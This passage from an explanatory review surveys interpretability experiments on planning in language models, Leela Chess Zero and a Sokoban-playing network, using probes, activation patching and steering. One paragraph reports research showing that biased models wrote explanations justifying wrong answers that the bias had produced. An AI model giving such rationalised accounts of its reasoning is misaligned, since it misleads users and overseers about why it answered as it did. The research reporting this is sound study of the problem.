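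Hanna and Ameisen use a second task to address the objection that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word. In this task, animals leave a group and the model has to write "is" or "are" before the number that remain. The larger models get the verb right and show similar features, even though "is 1" is hardly a single word. Small models can do the subtraction but still write "there are 1 dog". The results were weaker in a Spanish version with "el" and "la", where the models rarely had features for the coming noun and changing those they did have made little difference.

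These tasks meet both conditions, but only one word ahead. They don't show that a model compares candidates, because each description was meant to have one answer, which a model can reach directly.

### Rhymes in open models

Longer plans have been harder to find. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 models the first lines of couplets, and the 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% with an exact rhyme. At the end of the first line, they then suppressed the features for the original rhyme and boosted those for another. The model produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is good evidence of forward planning.

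To test for backward planning, they removed the last word of the second line and had the model fill it in while still steering the model toward the new rhyme. If the steered line had prepared for that rhyme, the model should have produced it more often after that line than after the original. It did so about equally often after both, so although the steering had changed the words in between, those changes didn't make the new rhyme easier to reach. In a few couplets, a feature for a specific word such as "night" became active shortly before a phrase like "in the night", so the larger models may occasionally plan a few words ahead.

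Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion with a simpler method that they applied to 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To steer a line from rhyming with "wing" to rhyming with "light", they computed

steering vector = 1.5 × (average activations for "-ight" lines − average activations for "-ing" lines)

and added it at one position near the end of the first line. In most models, this produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed at all. Gemma2 9B, for instance, changed "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

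They also tested whether the words before the rhyme led up to it. They deleted the last word of the second line and had the model fill the gap without seeing the first line. If the model had written a line such as "And stood for years, enduring every" to lead up to "trick", it should fill the gap with "trick" again. Every model supplied the right rhyme more often than chance would predict, and about as often for steered lines as for ordinary ones.

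The two backward tests may disagree because Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place. The model could still take the rhyme directly from it, which would hide any small contribution from the second line. Maar and colleagues' test removes that shortcut, but a couplet's theme can also help the model predict the rhyme. After a line about a bird's wing, a second line about soaring and joy suggests "sing" whether or not the model planned it. Steering partly controls for this because the first line stays the same, but the steering vector may also add some of the other lines' subject matter.

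All 23 models responded to steering at the last word of the first line, usually in early layers. Another problem is that changing the activations at that word is a lot like replacing it, and a model that reads a different word will naturally write a different line. Steering at the line break is more informative, because the model has finished reading the first line and has not yet begun the second, but it had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

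Ma and Rui compared the information probes can decode at the line break in a rhyming couplet with the information the model uses there. They trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyming word that ends the second line. In the largest model of each of three families, the probes did clearly better at the line break than at the first word of the second line, and this advantage was greater than in the family's smaller models. But in ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guesses based on word frequency.

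They then ran pairs of prompts whose first lines differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear", and patched activations from one run into the other. The figures show how often the model switched to the other prompt's rhyme when they patched every layer at one position:

| Model | Last word patched | Line break patched |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
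| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

In the 13 models other than Gemma-3-27B, patching the line break succeeded between 0% and 7% of the time. Probes could find the future rhyme at the line break in some of these models, but the models used the last word of the first line when producing the rhyme. The activations at the line break may just have contained a copy of the rhyming sound. A probe on the raw input would also do well in this test, since anyone who reads "fright" can guess that "night" or "light" may follow.

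Gemma-3-27B does use the line break. Around layer 30 of 62, patching the last word stops switching the rhyme and patching the line break starts to switch it. Ma and Rui traced most of this shift to five *attention heads*, components that move information between positions in the text. When they transferred only what these heads had taken from the last word, the rhyme switched 57% of the time, close to the 63% they got by replacing everything at the line break in the best single layer. The experiments used only five pairs of prompts, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between this model and the others is very large.

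Even in Gemma-3-27B, the five heads could be carrying a sound rather than a chosen word. Ma and Rui didn't test whether the model chose the words before the rhyme to lead up to it. Their result shows where the model stores the rhyme it has to match, but a model would need that information whether it planned the whole line or found a suitable word only at the end.

### Competing words and unwritten alternatives

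In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) looked for plans without fixing in advance how far ahead the planned word would be. Under their criteria, a feature has to point to a word that the model will write later. Suppressing the feature early has to remove that word from the output and change the next word and at least one other word before the later one. This is easier to satisfy than Hanna and Ameisen's second condition, because the changed words don't have to fit the later one. In the steered Qwen-3 couplets, the earlier words also changed, but without leading up to the new rhyme. An edit that merely disrupts a model can also change everything after it, so Nainani and colleagues excluded cases where the output became nonsense.

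Given the carrot couplet, Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No features met the criteria, and the features for "habit" mattered only just before the model wrote the word. Gemma-2-2B seems to have improvised its rhyme, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku planned its own.

The team then tested their method on 60 short programming tasks that the same model could solve. It found planning in 13, improvisation in 11, and neither in the other 36. In one planning case, the model had to sort a list by the second item in each entry, which Python numbers as 1. A feature pointing to that "1" was active before the model wrote the comma that comes before it. Suppressing the feature made the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma. The feature could represent a plan to write the "1", but it could also represent the request to sort by the second item, which would promote both the comma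 and the "1" too.

Another task provides rare evidence of a model representing two candidates. The program had to calculate tetrahedral numbers, using n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. An earlier version of Gemma-2-2B, not yet trained to follow instructions, had features for the "2" in this formula and for a minus sign from an incorrect formula. It wrote the incorrect formula, but when the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, it wrote the correct one.

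In this case, as with "rabbit" and "habit", a model represented two possible continuations and wrote the other when researchers suppressed one. This is evidence that the model represents alternatives, but a simple contest between associations, in which the strongest wins, would produce the same result. A model that was searching would also represent what each choice leads to, such as how a line ending in "habit" would read, and would choose based on how good that result was. Neither experiment found this. The other experiments on couplets and articles changed one target into another, so they don't test whether the model compares options.

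When a probe is trained on finished stories or couplets, each one supplies a label only for the continuation the model wrote, not for others it might have written. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that a single continuation can't show how a model represents alternative futures. One remedy is to have the model continue the same opening many times and test whether its activations before the continuations diverge predict the range of endings. To count as search, the model would also have to use those possibilities in choosing between them.

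*Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) examines how far ahead language models plan and their awareness of alternatives, or "branch awareness". Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how far ahead information is available during written reasoning. Jung and colleagues summarize the two studies as showing that the horizon depends on the task. The couplet experiments fit this, since Claude 3.5 Haiku had features for its rhyme about six tokens early, while Hanna and Ameisen seldom found planning several tokens ahead even in their largest Qwen-3 model.

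### Look-ahead that a model writes down

When a language model writes out its reasoning before answering, the text can look like a search even if the alternatives it lists had no effect on the answer. A model playing a game, for example, may write that one move allows a block, another loses, and a third wins, without those comparisons having affected its move. Maar and colleagues cite Turpin and colleagues (2023), who biased models toward wrong answers and found that they often wrote explanations justifying those answers. The bias had evidently pushed the models toward an answer before they wrote the argument for it.

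Games make it easier to check such reasoning because the best moves are known. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) trained language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters to write some reasoning and then choose a move in tic-tac-toe. A complete search of the game supplied the correct moves for training. The trained models chose a best move on 27% to 76% of boards, depending on the model and the setup. Before this training, they did so on 0.4% to 8% of boards, even when the researchers made them use the same answer format.

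Nagar and Tan probed the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote any reasoning. In the best-performing model, probes perfectly decoded whose turn it was and how far the game had gone, both before and after training. They only partly decoded the strategic situation, such as whether a player had to block. Training made the model play much better but didn't make the strategic situation any easier to decode at the end of the prompt. The model may have worked out the strategy later, as it wrote, which these probes would have missed.

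Some behavioural evidence suggests that the trained models didn't reliably work out the consequences of their moves. When a tic-tac-toe board is rotated or reflected, the winning moves rotate or reflect with it. A model that correctly followed the consequences of its moves should therefore choose the corresponding square on the new board, unless several moves are equally good. The models did so only about 57% of the time, whether or not they had trained on versions of that board.

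The researchers also patched activations at the point where the model gives its answer, using 100 pairs of boards with different best moves. Patching layer 25 of 28 produced the other board's best move in 66 pairs, compared with 10 without patching and 12 with activations from an unrelated board. Patching layers 13, 17 or 21 had no effect. This locates the information that determines the move, but doesn't show whether the written reasoning helped produce it.

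To test whether a model relies on its written look-ahead, an experimenter could edit the reasoning before the model answers. If the model has written that taking the corner loses, the experimenter can change the line of play so that taking the corner clearly wins. A model that relies on the written look-ahead should then take the corner. If it keeps its original move, the written look-ahead probably didn't decide the move, and any search that did must have happened in the activations.

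## Testing whether look-ahead decides the move in a chess network

A chess network produces no intermediate text before it outputs a move, so any look-ahead has to take place in its activations. The most detailed evidence comes from Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, a leading chess engine. In normal play, Leela combines a neural network with a program that searches a tree of future moves. The network's policy output gives each legal move a probability, which the program uses to choose which moves to explore first, and its value output estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. In training, the policy learns to predict which moves the tree search will visit most, but this doesn't settle whether the network itself learns to search.

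Jenner and colleagues studied the policy without the tree search. The policy picks a move in a single pass through the network's 15 layers. A bot that plays this way has been rated above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, clearly below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

The network keeps separate activations for each of the board's 64 squares, and attention heads move information between them. It computes a move's final score from only two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that it might also store future moves on the squares they involve.

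### Three tests on one line of play

In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. The rook's move is the third, counting both players' moves. If the network chooses the knight move because it leads to checkmate, its activations at h4 should affect that choice, even though the knight never goes there.

The team tested this with activation patching. They ran the network on a slightly altered board where the first move no longer works, then copied activations from that run into the run on the original board, one square at a time. They measured how much this lowered the log odds of the correct move, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the move's probability. Copying the activations for the third move's landing square at layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 13%.

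The altered square was bound to matter because it is the only difference between the two inputs, and so was the first move's landing square because the network reads that move's score partly from it. Jenner and colleagues set these two aside, along with the third move's square, and picked the most influential of the other 61 squares in each puzzle. Even these lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would take a move from 50% to 37%. The order in which the squares matter also fits look-ahead. The altered square matters most in the early layers, the third move's square becomes important in the middle layers, and the first move's square matters most at the end.

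The best candidate for carrying the information from h4 to g6 is L12H12, head 12 in layer 12. An attention head gives a weight to every pair of squares, 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, and in 30% of puzzles the largest weight in L12H12 was the one that carries information from the third move's square to the first move's. Setting this one weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had much less effect. In most puzzles, though, zeroing the one weight lowered the log odds by less than 1.5, so this link can't be the whole mechanism.

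A related experiment comes closer to showing that the network predicts what a future move would achieve. Some heads mostly connect squares that a particular piece could move between, so a "rook head" mostly connects squares in the same row or column. In puzzles that continue beyond the third move, Jenner and colleagues blocked the information these heads carry from the square where the third move lands. Blocking the heads that matched the piece landing there lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

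The last test was a probe. It took the first move's landing square as given and scored every square y as a possible landing square for the third move:

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_1)

Here h_y and h_1 are the activations at y and at the first move's square, and U and V are fitted matrices. The highest-scoring square was the right one 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% for a copy of the network with random weights. (A strong predictor fitted to the raw board would have been a useful further control.)

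These tests are good evidence that Leela represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one, but they don't show that it calculates the sequence of moves anew in each position. It might have learned in training a pattern that spans several moves, such as "a knight sacrifice here works if a rook can reach the edge file and the king can't get out." Applying that pattern would require information about h4, so patching h4 would disrupt it even if the network weren't searching. Cruz, who extended the experiments, acknowledges that his results can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

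### How the choice of puzzles limits the result

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept about 22,500, or 2.5%. They kept a puzzle only if Leela assigned a probability of at least 50% to each of the player's moves in the solution, while a much weaker network, with 390,000 parameters, assigned each of them at most 10%. The weaker network also had to assign at least 50% to the opponent's reply, so that there was one clear line of play to look for.

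They chose the altered boards in a similar way. A program added or removed a pawn, or moved another piece, which produced a few hundred candidates per puzzle. It kept alterations that cut Leela's probability for the correct move to below 10% but lowered the weaker network's log odds for that move by no more than 0.2. It discarded those that made the position much better for the player, since these often just make another move obviously good. From the rest, it took the alteration that changed the weaker network's preferences least. The test therefore picks out whatever Leela computes that the weaker network misses, which could be look-ahead or better pattern recognition.

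Because the puzzles were selected, the results can't be used to estimate how often Leela looks ahead in an ordinary game. The selection also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the chosen puzzles, the opponent replies by moving to the square the player has just moved to, compared with 47% of the original puzzles. Most of the effects were similar but weaker in the remaining 17%. The exception was attention head L12H12. In those puzzles, cutting its supposed look-ahead link had less effect than cutting all the others.

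The requirement that the opponent's reply be obvious is the most serious limit for the question of search. It excludes positions where the opponent has two good replies and the player needs a different follow-up to each. Those are the positions where following a single line would differ most from searching a tree.

### Longer lines and rival lines

Cruz applied the same methods to puzzles with longer solutions, including 2,200 with seven moves, counting the opponent's replies. Patching the fifth move's square had a clear effect in many puzzles. Patching the square of the seventh move, the player's fourth, had a small effect, and the probe for that move did only slightly better on Leela than on a random network. Seven moves is probably close to the limit of what the network can represent.

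The network seems to reuse the same attention head at different points in a sequence of moves. L12H12 responds most when the opponent captures on the square a player has just entered and the player then moves somewhere else. It responds to this pattern at moves one to three and again at moves three to five. We wouldn't particularly expect this from a network that had memorised each combination separately, so the result favours a more general procedure. However, other heads take over in other kinds of position. L12H12 matters more when checkmate is near, while a neighbouring head, L12H17, matters more when it isn't.

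Probes can decode the opponent's moves, but patching the squares of those moves has little direct effect. The reason is unclear, though Jenner and colleagues suggest it may be that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the player's first move look any worse.

To find out whether Leela looks ahead along more than one line, Cruz searched for puzzles in which it gives at least 30% probability to each of two first moves and has a clear continuation for both. Only about 600 of more than four million puzzles met all the conditions. Patching the third move's square in one line often raised the odds of the first move in the other line, as one would expect if the network were comparing the two lines.

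But this shift can occur without any weighing, because the probabilities have to add up to 100%. Suppose moves A and B each have 45% and all other moves share 10%. If patching halves B's share and leaves the other shares alone, rescaling the total to 100% raises A to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.225 + 0.10) = 58%. L12H12 also seemed to handle the two lines independently.

The experiment shows that more than one possible future can affect the choice. If the network scores each line by how well it ends and then favours the higher score, it is already making a simple comparison of candidates. But nobody has shown that the scores depend on how the lines end. An experimenter could test this by patching in activations from a board where line A wins a pawn instead of a queen. A network that compares outcomes should switch to line B if B wins a rook, but stay with A if B wins nothing.

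In *38.3*, a podcast interview (Filan, 2024), Jenner described a suggestive but unpublished experiment. In puzzles with two ways to begin a checkmate, disrupting one of them left the network's estimate of its winning chances high, while disrupting both made it fall. A search that values a position by its best available move would behave like this. The team tried only a few puzzles, which they set up themselves, because it was hard to find many suitable ones automatically. Jenner also said that the published tests can't show whether the network tries each first move and evaluates what follows, or starts from a possible checkmate and finds a move that prepares it.

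There is some evidence that Leela represents more than one candidate move and predicts consequences, but only a hint that it chooses between candidates by comparing their results, so the evidence is not enough to show search.

### Correct moves that disappear

Jenner used only puzzles that Leela solved. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied puzzles that Leela got wrong and found that the right move had often ranked first partway through the network.

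They used the *logit lens*, which reads a provisional move from each layer. To read layer 8, for example, they kept the activations after that layer, zeroed out everything that later layers would add, and passed the result to the normal policy output. Leela rescales its activations after every step, so they kept the later rescaling to put the activations in the form that the policy output normally receives. The method involves no training, because a readout trained to match the final move would tend to hide cases where a layer's provisional move differs from it.

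The provisional moves make sense as chess. In a tournament between versions of the network cut off at different layers, their ratings rose from 609 after the first layer to about 1,000 in the middle, 1,670 after the second-to-last layer and 2,268 for the full network. In one puzzle, the provisional move captured material in early layers, gave check in later ones, and was the winning knight sacrifice only in the last two.

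Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle *forgotten* if the correct move ranks first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. Using filters like Jenner's, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. In each forgotten puzzle, Leela also had to assign a probability above 50% to every later move of the solution when given the preceding moves, so it could at least follow the winning line once the first move was played.

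Because the network has many layers, the correct move might sometimes rank first in one of them by luck. But in 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, it still ranked first after the last layer's attention step. The one remaining step, which processes each square separately, then replaced it with a wrong move.

The look-ahead tests gave much the same results on forgotten puzzles as on solved ones. Patching the third move's square again had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers. Cutting the link in L12H12 lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of forgotten puzzles. In one mate-in-two, this reduced the correct move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. Probes found the third move's square with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

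These averages could hide many puzzles without look-ahead, so the team also checked puzzles individually. In 85.9% of the forgotten puzzles they could test, patching the third move's square had a larger effect than 95% of patches to random squares. They then took the 2,068 of these in which the correct move ranked first at the second-to-last layer. Cutting the L12H12 link knocked the correct move out of first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 5.8% for cutting the head's strongest other link. Look-ahead evidently helped to put the correct move first in many puzzles, though perhaps not in all.

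Finding a working look-ahead mechanism doesn't tell you what the network will do, because a later step can override its result, much as a habit can override a goal-directed choice. A wrong move also doesn't show that look-ahead is absent. In the revaluation tests on mazes, a network's look-ahead might now select a right turn, but the network might still turn left. An investigator who looked only at the turn would wrongly conclude that the network had no plan.

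"Solved and then forgotten" may overstate what happens inside Leela. Among the 2,068 puzzles, the correct move's median probability was only 39% when it ranked first at the second-to-last layer. The value output also gives little sign that the network had detected a win. On forgotten puzzles, it put the chance of winning at 21.6% on average, but at 75.6% after the correct move was played. A search that had found that move and evaluated its result should have given a figure close to 75.6%. Instead, the estimate is close to 23.0%, the average over the moves the policy might play, weighted by their probabilities. The value output reads the final layer, so information about the win might have been present earlier and lost there too. Still, the evidence directly shows only that look-ahead raised the correct move's probability and that the last layers then lowered it.

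### What overrides them, and whether training wanted it

In the puzzles with forgotten moves, the solution involves a sacrifice 87.3% of the time, and the correct first move is usually a check or a capture. Leela replaces that move with a quiet one in 68.3% of these puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that Leela generally prefers safe play, which is sensible in most positions but wrong in these.

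They measured such preferences with hand-written scores from an older chess engine, Stockfish 8, for things like king safety and threats. The preference of a layer for a concept c is the average change in c that its moves would bring:

Δc = Σ π(m) [c(after m) − c(before)]

π(m) is the probability that the layer gives to move m. If a quiet move with a probability of 0.7 adds 20 points of king safety, and a sacrifice with a probability of 0.3 loses 30, then Δc is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 30 = 5. Across 10,000 ordinary positions, the late layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

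To test whether this preference causes the override, the researchers calculated which direction in the activations most increases it, then pushed the activations the opposite way. The best setting reduced the emphasis on the opponent's threats at the second-to-last layer. They chose it using a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, where it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.5%. The network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. The same setting recovered the correct solution in 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles outside that set.

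This is strong evidence that something close to a preference for safety contributes to the override, but the push did more than prevent the override. With it, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that it had never solved at any layer. Making the network bolder favours checks, captures and sacrifices, which are often the answer in puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues found that concepts more closely tied to such moves did tend to steer better, but three of their four safety concepts worked better than that tie would predict.

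With steering at layer 2, the correct move's probability in the recovered puzzles stayed close to normal through the middle of the network, and about three quarters of the gain in its log odds came in the final layer. The steering had mostly weakened the override rather than produced a better solution earlier in the network.

There was another possible explanation. Leela learns to match the results of a tree search, so perhaps the search itself would have favoured the safe move, and the network was doing as it had been taught. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search with the settings used in training to find out what the target would have been for each puzzle. The table shows the probability of the correct move at each stage:

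| | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Second-to-last layer, median | 26% | 47% |
| Final layer, median | 16% | 80% |
| Training target, average | 93% | 95% |

The search's top move was correct in 99.4% of forgotten puzzles, so the training target doesn't explain the mistake. By the measure used in training, the second-to-last layer was closer to the target than the final layer in 77.5% of forgotten puzzles, but in only 7.3% of solved ones. The final layer usually helps a great deal, as the increase in playing strength also shows. These positions probably never came up in training, and the final layer's correction, which works well elsewhere, seems to make the output worse on them.

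### When interventions mislead

Patching, cutting and steering all put a network into states that it might never reach on its own. If the network then performs badly, the experimenter may simply have broken something. Jenner told Filan that subtracting the direction a probe had found for the future move often ruined Leela's play, but that random changes to the activations ruined it about as much. The damage from the subtraction was therefore not evidence that the network uses that direction. Editing the activations so that Leela played a different, predicted move would have been much more convincing, but the team had no such result.

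Patching is safer than zeroing because the copied activations come from a real board, but combining activations for one square from one board with those for 63 squares from another may produce a pattern that no actual position does. Sandmann and colleagues' version of Leela also takes the seven previous positions as input, so after they altered a board, no legal move led to it from the position before. They got similar results when they repeated the patching with the current position copied into every earlier slot, and with a version of the network that ignores history.

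Their steering pushed every square's activations by half the average length of an activation vector, which is a large change. But it corrected thousands of wrong moves, and damage to the network is unlikely to explain that, because damage easily makes good moves bad but should rarely turn a wrong move into the single right one. The team also tried 50 random directions, choosing the best strength for each in the same way, and on average these produced nowhere near as much improvement.

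A component can still matter even if removing it changes little. The interventions had no effect on some of Jenner's puzzles, even after the filtering. He told Filan that the team could usually explain these cases when they looked at them individually, but granted that this might not convince anyone else. Leela may not look ahead in those puzzles, or the information may reach the first move's square by another path.

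Sandmann and colleagues found one such path in L13H3, a head in the next layer that Cruz had already linked to look-ahead. Cutting the L12H12 link alone displaced the correct move in 29.9% of the 2,068 puzzles. Cutting the corresponding link in L13H3 as well raised the figure to 44.4%. Some of the apparent independence from look-ahead therefore arose because one head compensated for the other, and there may be further paths that they didn't cut. Each extra cut also does more general damage, so the control needs the same number of cuts. Cutting the strongest unrelated link in both heads displaced the correct move in only 7.5% of the puzzles.

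## Tracing the search procedure in a Sokoban network

In the chess experiments, researchers alter a network's activity and infer from the effect what that activity was for. A more direct approach is to read the search procedure from the activations that hold a plan and the weights that update them. The DRC, the recurrent network that plays Sokoban, is well suited to this approach because its activations are laid out like the board, so they can represent a plan as a route across the squares.

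### Decoding the plan square by square

Bush and colleagues guessed that a DRC would plan in terms of single squares. For each square, they asked from which direction the agent would next step onto it and in which direction the agent would next push a box off it. The correct answer to each question is one of the four directions or "never", depending on what the agent goes on to do.

The researchers trained linear probes, each with only 160 weights (5 × 32), to predict the next push from a square using the 32 activations that a layer keeps for that square. These probes did far better than probes trained on the raw board. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to the input hardly helped them, but it helped the raw-board probes a lot. The network therefore seems to combine information from across the board and store the next push from a square at that square. When the researchers drew the predictions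 as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

To watch these plans develop, the team made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the decoded plan increasingly matched the agent's later behaviour. In individual levels, routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at once. Sometimes a longer route replaced an initial short one because the short route required the agent to push from a square it couldn't reach.

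In one set of levels, the agent starts beside a box, with a target just beyond it in the entrance to a corridor and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the near box onto the near target earns an immediate reward but permanently blocks the corridor. The agent solved at least half of the levels with two-square corridors without extra thinking steps, but needed three to solve at least half of those with 14-square corridors. In the published examples, a route grew back from the far end of the corridor, and the planned push changed once the route reached the entrance.

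Bush and colleagues also changed the board in the middle of a level to test whether a network with fixed weights responds when its actions would have different consequences. When they added a wall across a planned route, the network found another route in all five published examples. When they removed a wall and opened a shorter route, the network changed its plan in three of five examples. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network treats some routes as finished and stops working on them. The examples come from handmade levels, so these proportions are weak evidence of how often the network adapts in general.

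### Writing a different plan into the network

Adding a probe's weights for one answer, w_k, to a square's activations raises that answer's score by w_k · w_k. Bush and colleagues used this to rewrite plans in levels that offer a short and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. They added the vector for "never" to the squares of the short route, and the vector for the desired direction to the first square of the long route. An edit succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rates, with those for random vectors of similar size in brackets:

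| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent walks the long route | 94.6% (33.7%) | 90.1% (29.8%) | 98.8% (27.8%) |
| Agent pushes a box along the long route | 56.2% (31.5%) | 72.7% (30.9%) | 80.6% (4.1%) |

The box result in layer 3 is the most convincing, because random vectors almost never worked there. In the walking levels, the random vectors' success rates varied so widely that some must have worked quite often, perhaps because almost any disturbance along the short route makes the agent avoid it. Still, the researchers specified only the first square of the long route, and in the published examples the plan decoded from the network contained the rest.

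In another experiment, the team used 200 levels with the corridor trap, none of which the agent solved without extra time. They edited the network's representation of one square, the target in the corridor's mouth, to indicate that the agent would later step through it into the corridor. In layer 2, this edit often made the agent push the box out of the way, although it contained no information about the box. Editing the box's direction in the same layer worked no better than using random vectors. The network therefore seems to use a later part of its plan to correct an earlier part, which is strong evidence that the decoded arrows belong to a planning process.

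The plans also appear in training at about the same time as the benefit from thinking steps. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The copies whose plans could be decoded more accurately also solved more additional levels when given five thinking steps. Many abilities improve together early in training, so this correlation adds only modest support.

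### The channels that hold the plan

Probes can show that a network has a plan without showing how it made the plan. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traces that process in a separately trained DRC that also has three layers. Each layer has 32 *channels*, and each channel is a grid with one number per square. The team inspected all 96 channels and classed 59 as *path channels*. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high number on a square means that the agent will push a box right from there. Twenty of the path channels follow boxes, 10 follow the agent and 29 combine several directions. The other 37 channels include some for the next move, some for the locations of objects, and 21 that the team could not interpret.

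Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, while others reach as far as 50 moves ahead. The network needs both kinds because two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel stores the second push until the agent has made the first, and then a short-term channel stores it.

To test the labels, the team erased what channels had stored from earlier steps and let the network recompute their values from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Because the groups differ in size, the team also erased random sets of 37 path channels, which still cut the solve rate by 41.3%.

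Taufeeque and colleagues then edited activations to make the agent take a different next move. Editing the box channels worked 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for edits based on box probes. For the agent's own movement, editing the channels worked 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for probe-based edits. They conclude that the probes had found a predictive representation rather than a causal one, because a probe also gives weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The results for the agent's movement support this, but the difference for boxes is small. The highest success rate, 99.7%, came from editing channels that hold only the next move. Those channels feed directly into the output, so controlling the agent through them is not evidence of planning.

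### How routes grow and disappear

The network updates its channels by *convolution*. A small grid of weights, called a kernel, computes each square's new value from the old values of that square and its neighbours. The same weights apply all over the board, so anyone who understands a kernel knows what it does on every square.

Some kernels respond to the board and start short route segments beside boxes and targets. *Plan extension kernels* then lengthen these segments. A box pushed right ends up one square to the right, so the forward kernel for the "right" channel copies activation one square to the right. A backward kernel copies it one square to the left, which extends a route from a target toward a box. Other kernels make turns, for instance by copying activation from a "right" channel to a "down" channel. Their weights are smaller, so routes tend to continue straight until something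 stops them.

A simplified version with made-up weights shows how this can connect a box to a target. Let R(x) be the activation for "push right" on square x of a corridor:

new R(x) = 0.8 R(x − 1) + 0.8 R(x + 1) + e(x)

The first term extends routes forward, the second extends them backward, and e(x) is the direct contribution from the board. Suppose the box is on square 1 and the target is on square 6. The last push starts from square 5, so e is 1 on squares 1 and 5 and 0 between them. After the first update, those two squares have an activation of 1. After the second, squares 2 and 4 have 0.8. After the third, the two pieces meet on square 3, which receives 0.64 from each side. Its total of 1.28 is twice what it would have without the piece from the target, so connecting the pieces strengthens the route.

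If we remove the target and put a wall on square 4, with e = −2 there, square 2 still has 0.8 after the second update, but square 3 has 0.8 × (−2) = −1.6. After the third update, square 2 has 0.8 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1.6) = −0.48. The same weight that extends a route back from the target therefore also erases a route that runs into a wall.

Taufeeque and colleagues found this kind of pruning on a 20 × 20 board. A route growing backward from the target continued straight at a junction, turned at one wall and ran into another. Negative activation spread back from the second wall and weakened the straight branch at the junction. The other branch could then grow until it met the route from the box. When the team made the negative activations near the wall positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall.

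They repeated this intervention in 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan had collapsed beside a square with negative activation. Making that square's activation positive prevented the collapse in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels but only 48.9% in short-term ones. The short-term figure may be lower because those channels also use negative values when routes compete.

### Choosing between two equal routes

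In one test level, the agent can push a box to its target by two equally long routes, down then right or right then down. By the second tick, parts of both routes are active, and the "down" and "right" channels have similar values on the box's square. The extension kernels keep lengthening both routes over the next few ticks.

Meanwhile, the short-term channels for different directions inhibit one another on each square, and each channel reinforces itself. Suppose each direction's new value is twice its old value minus the other direction's. If "down" starts at 0.52 and "right" at 0.50, the gap between them triples with every update, as the values become 0.54 and 0.48, then 0.60 and 0.42, then 0.78 and 0.24.

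In the actual level, "down" wins by the last tick of the second step. Neither route is better, but the network's weights reinforce "down" slightly more than "right". The extension kernels then strengthen the rest of the winning route, and the other fades. When the team zeroed the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active, so the inhibition between these channels causes the network to settle on one route.

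### Larger boards and other training runs

The mechanism also explains why the DRC in Taufeeque and colleagues' earlier study failed on zig-zag levels larger than 15 × 15. Activation in the path channels fades as a route gets longer. With the made-up weight of 0.8 per square, only about 11% (0.8¹⁰) would remain after ten squares. Multiplying the weight by 1.2 would leave about 66% (0.96¹⁰).

When the team multiplied the real network's recurrent kernels by 1.2, the network solved zig-zag levels up to 25 × 25. It also solved a 40 × 40 version of the level with the dead end, although it had failed the 30 × 30 version before the change. Stronger scaling was less reliable. The paper's main text recommends a factor of 1.4, but its appendix shows a case where that factor left a plan stuck in a loop while activations elsewhere changed chaotically. The improvement at 1.2 is good evidence for the proposed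 mechanism, because a network that had only memorized routes on small boards would be unlikely to solve much larger ones after its weights were scaled up.

The team examined four more networks from separate training runs, using an automatic method to label their channels. All four had short- and long-term path channels and similar extension kernels, and most of the networks showed the same inhibition between directions. The automatic labels matched the handmade ones only moderately well, and this evidence comes from inspecting the networks rather than intervening on them. Still, the similarities make it unlikely that the first network was a fluke. In that network, the inhibition had emerged after 19 million training steps, less than 1% of the total.

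### Search or spreading activation

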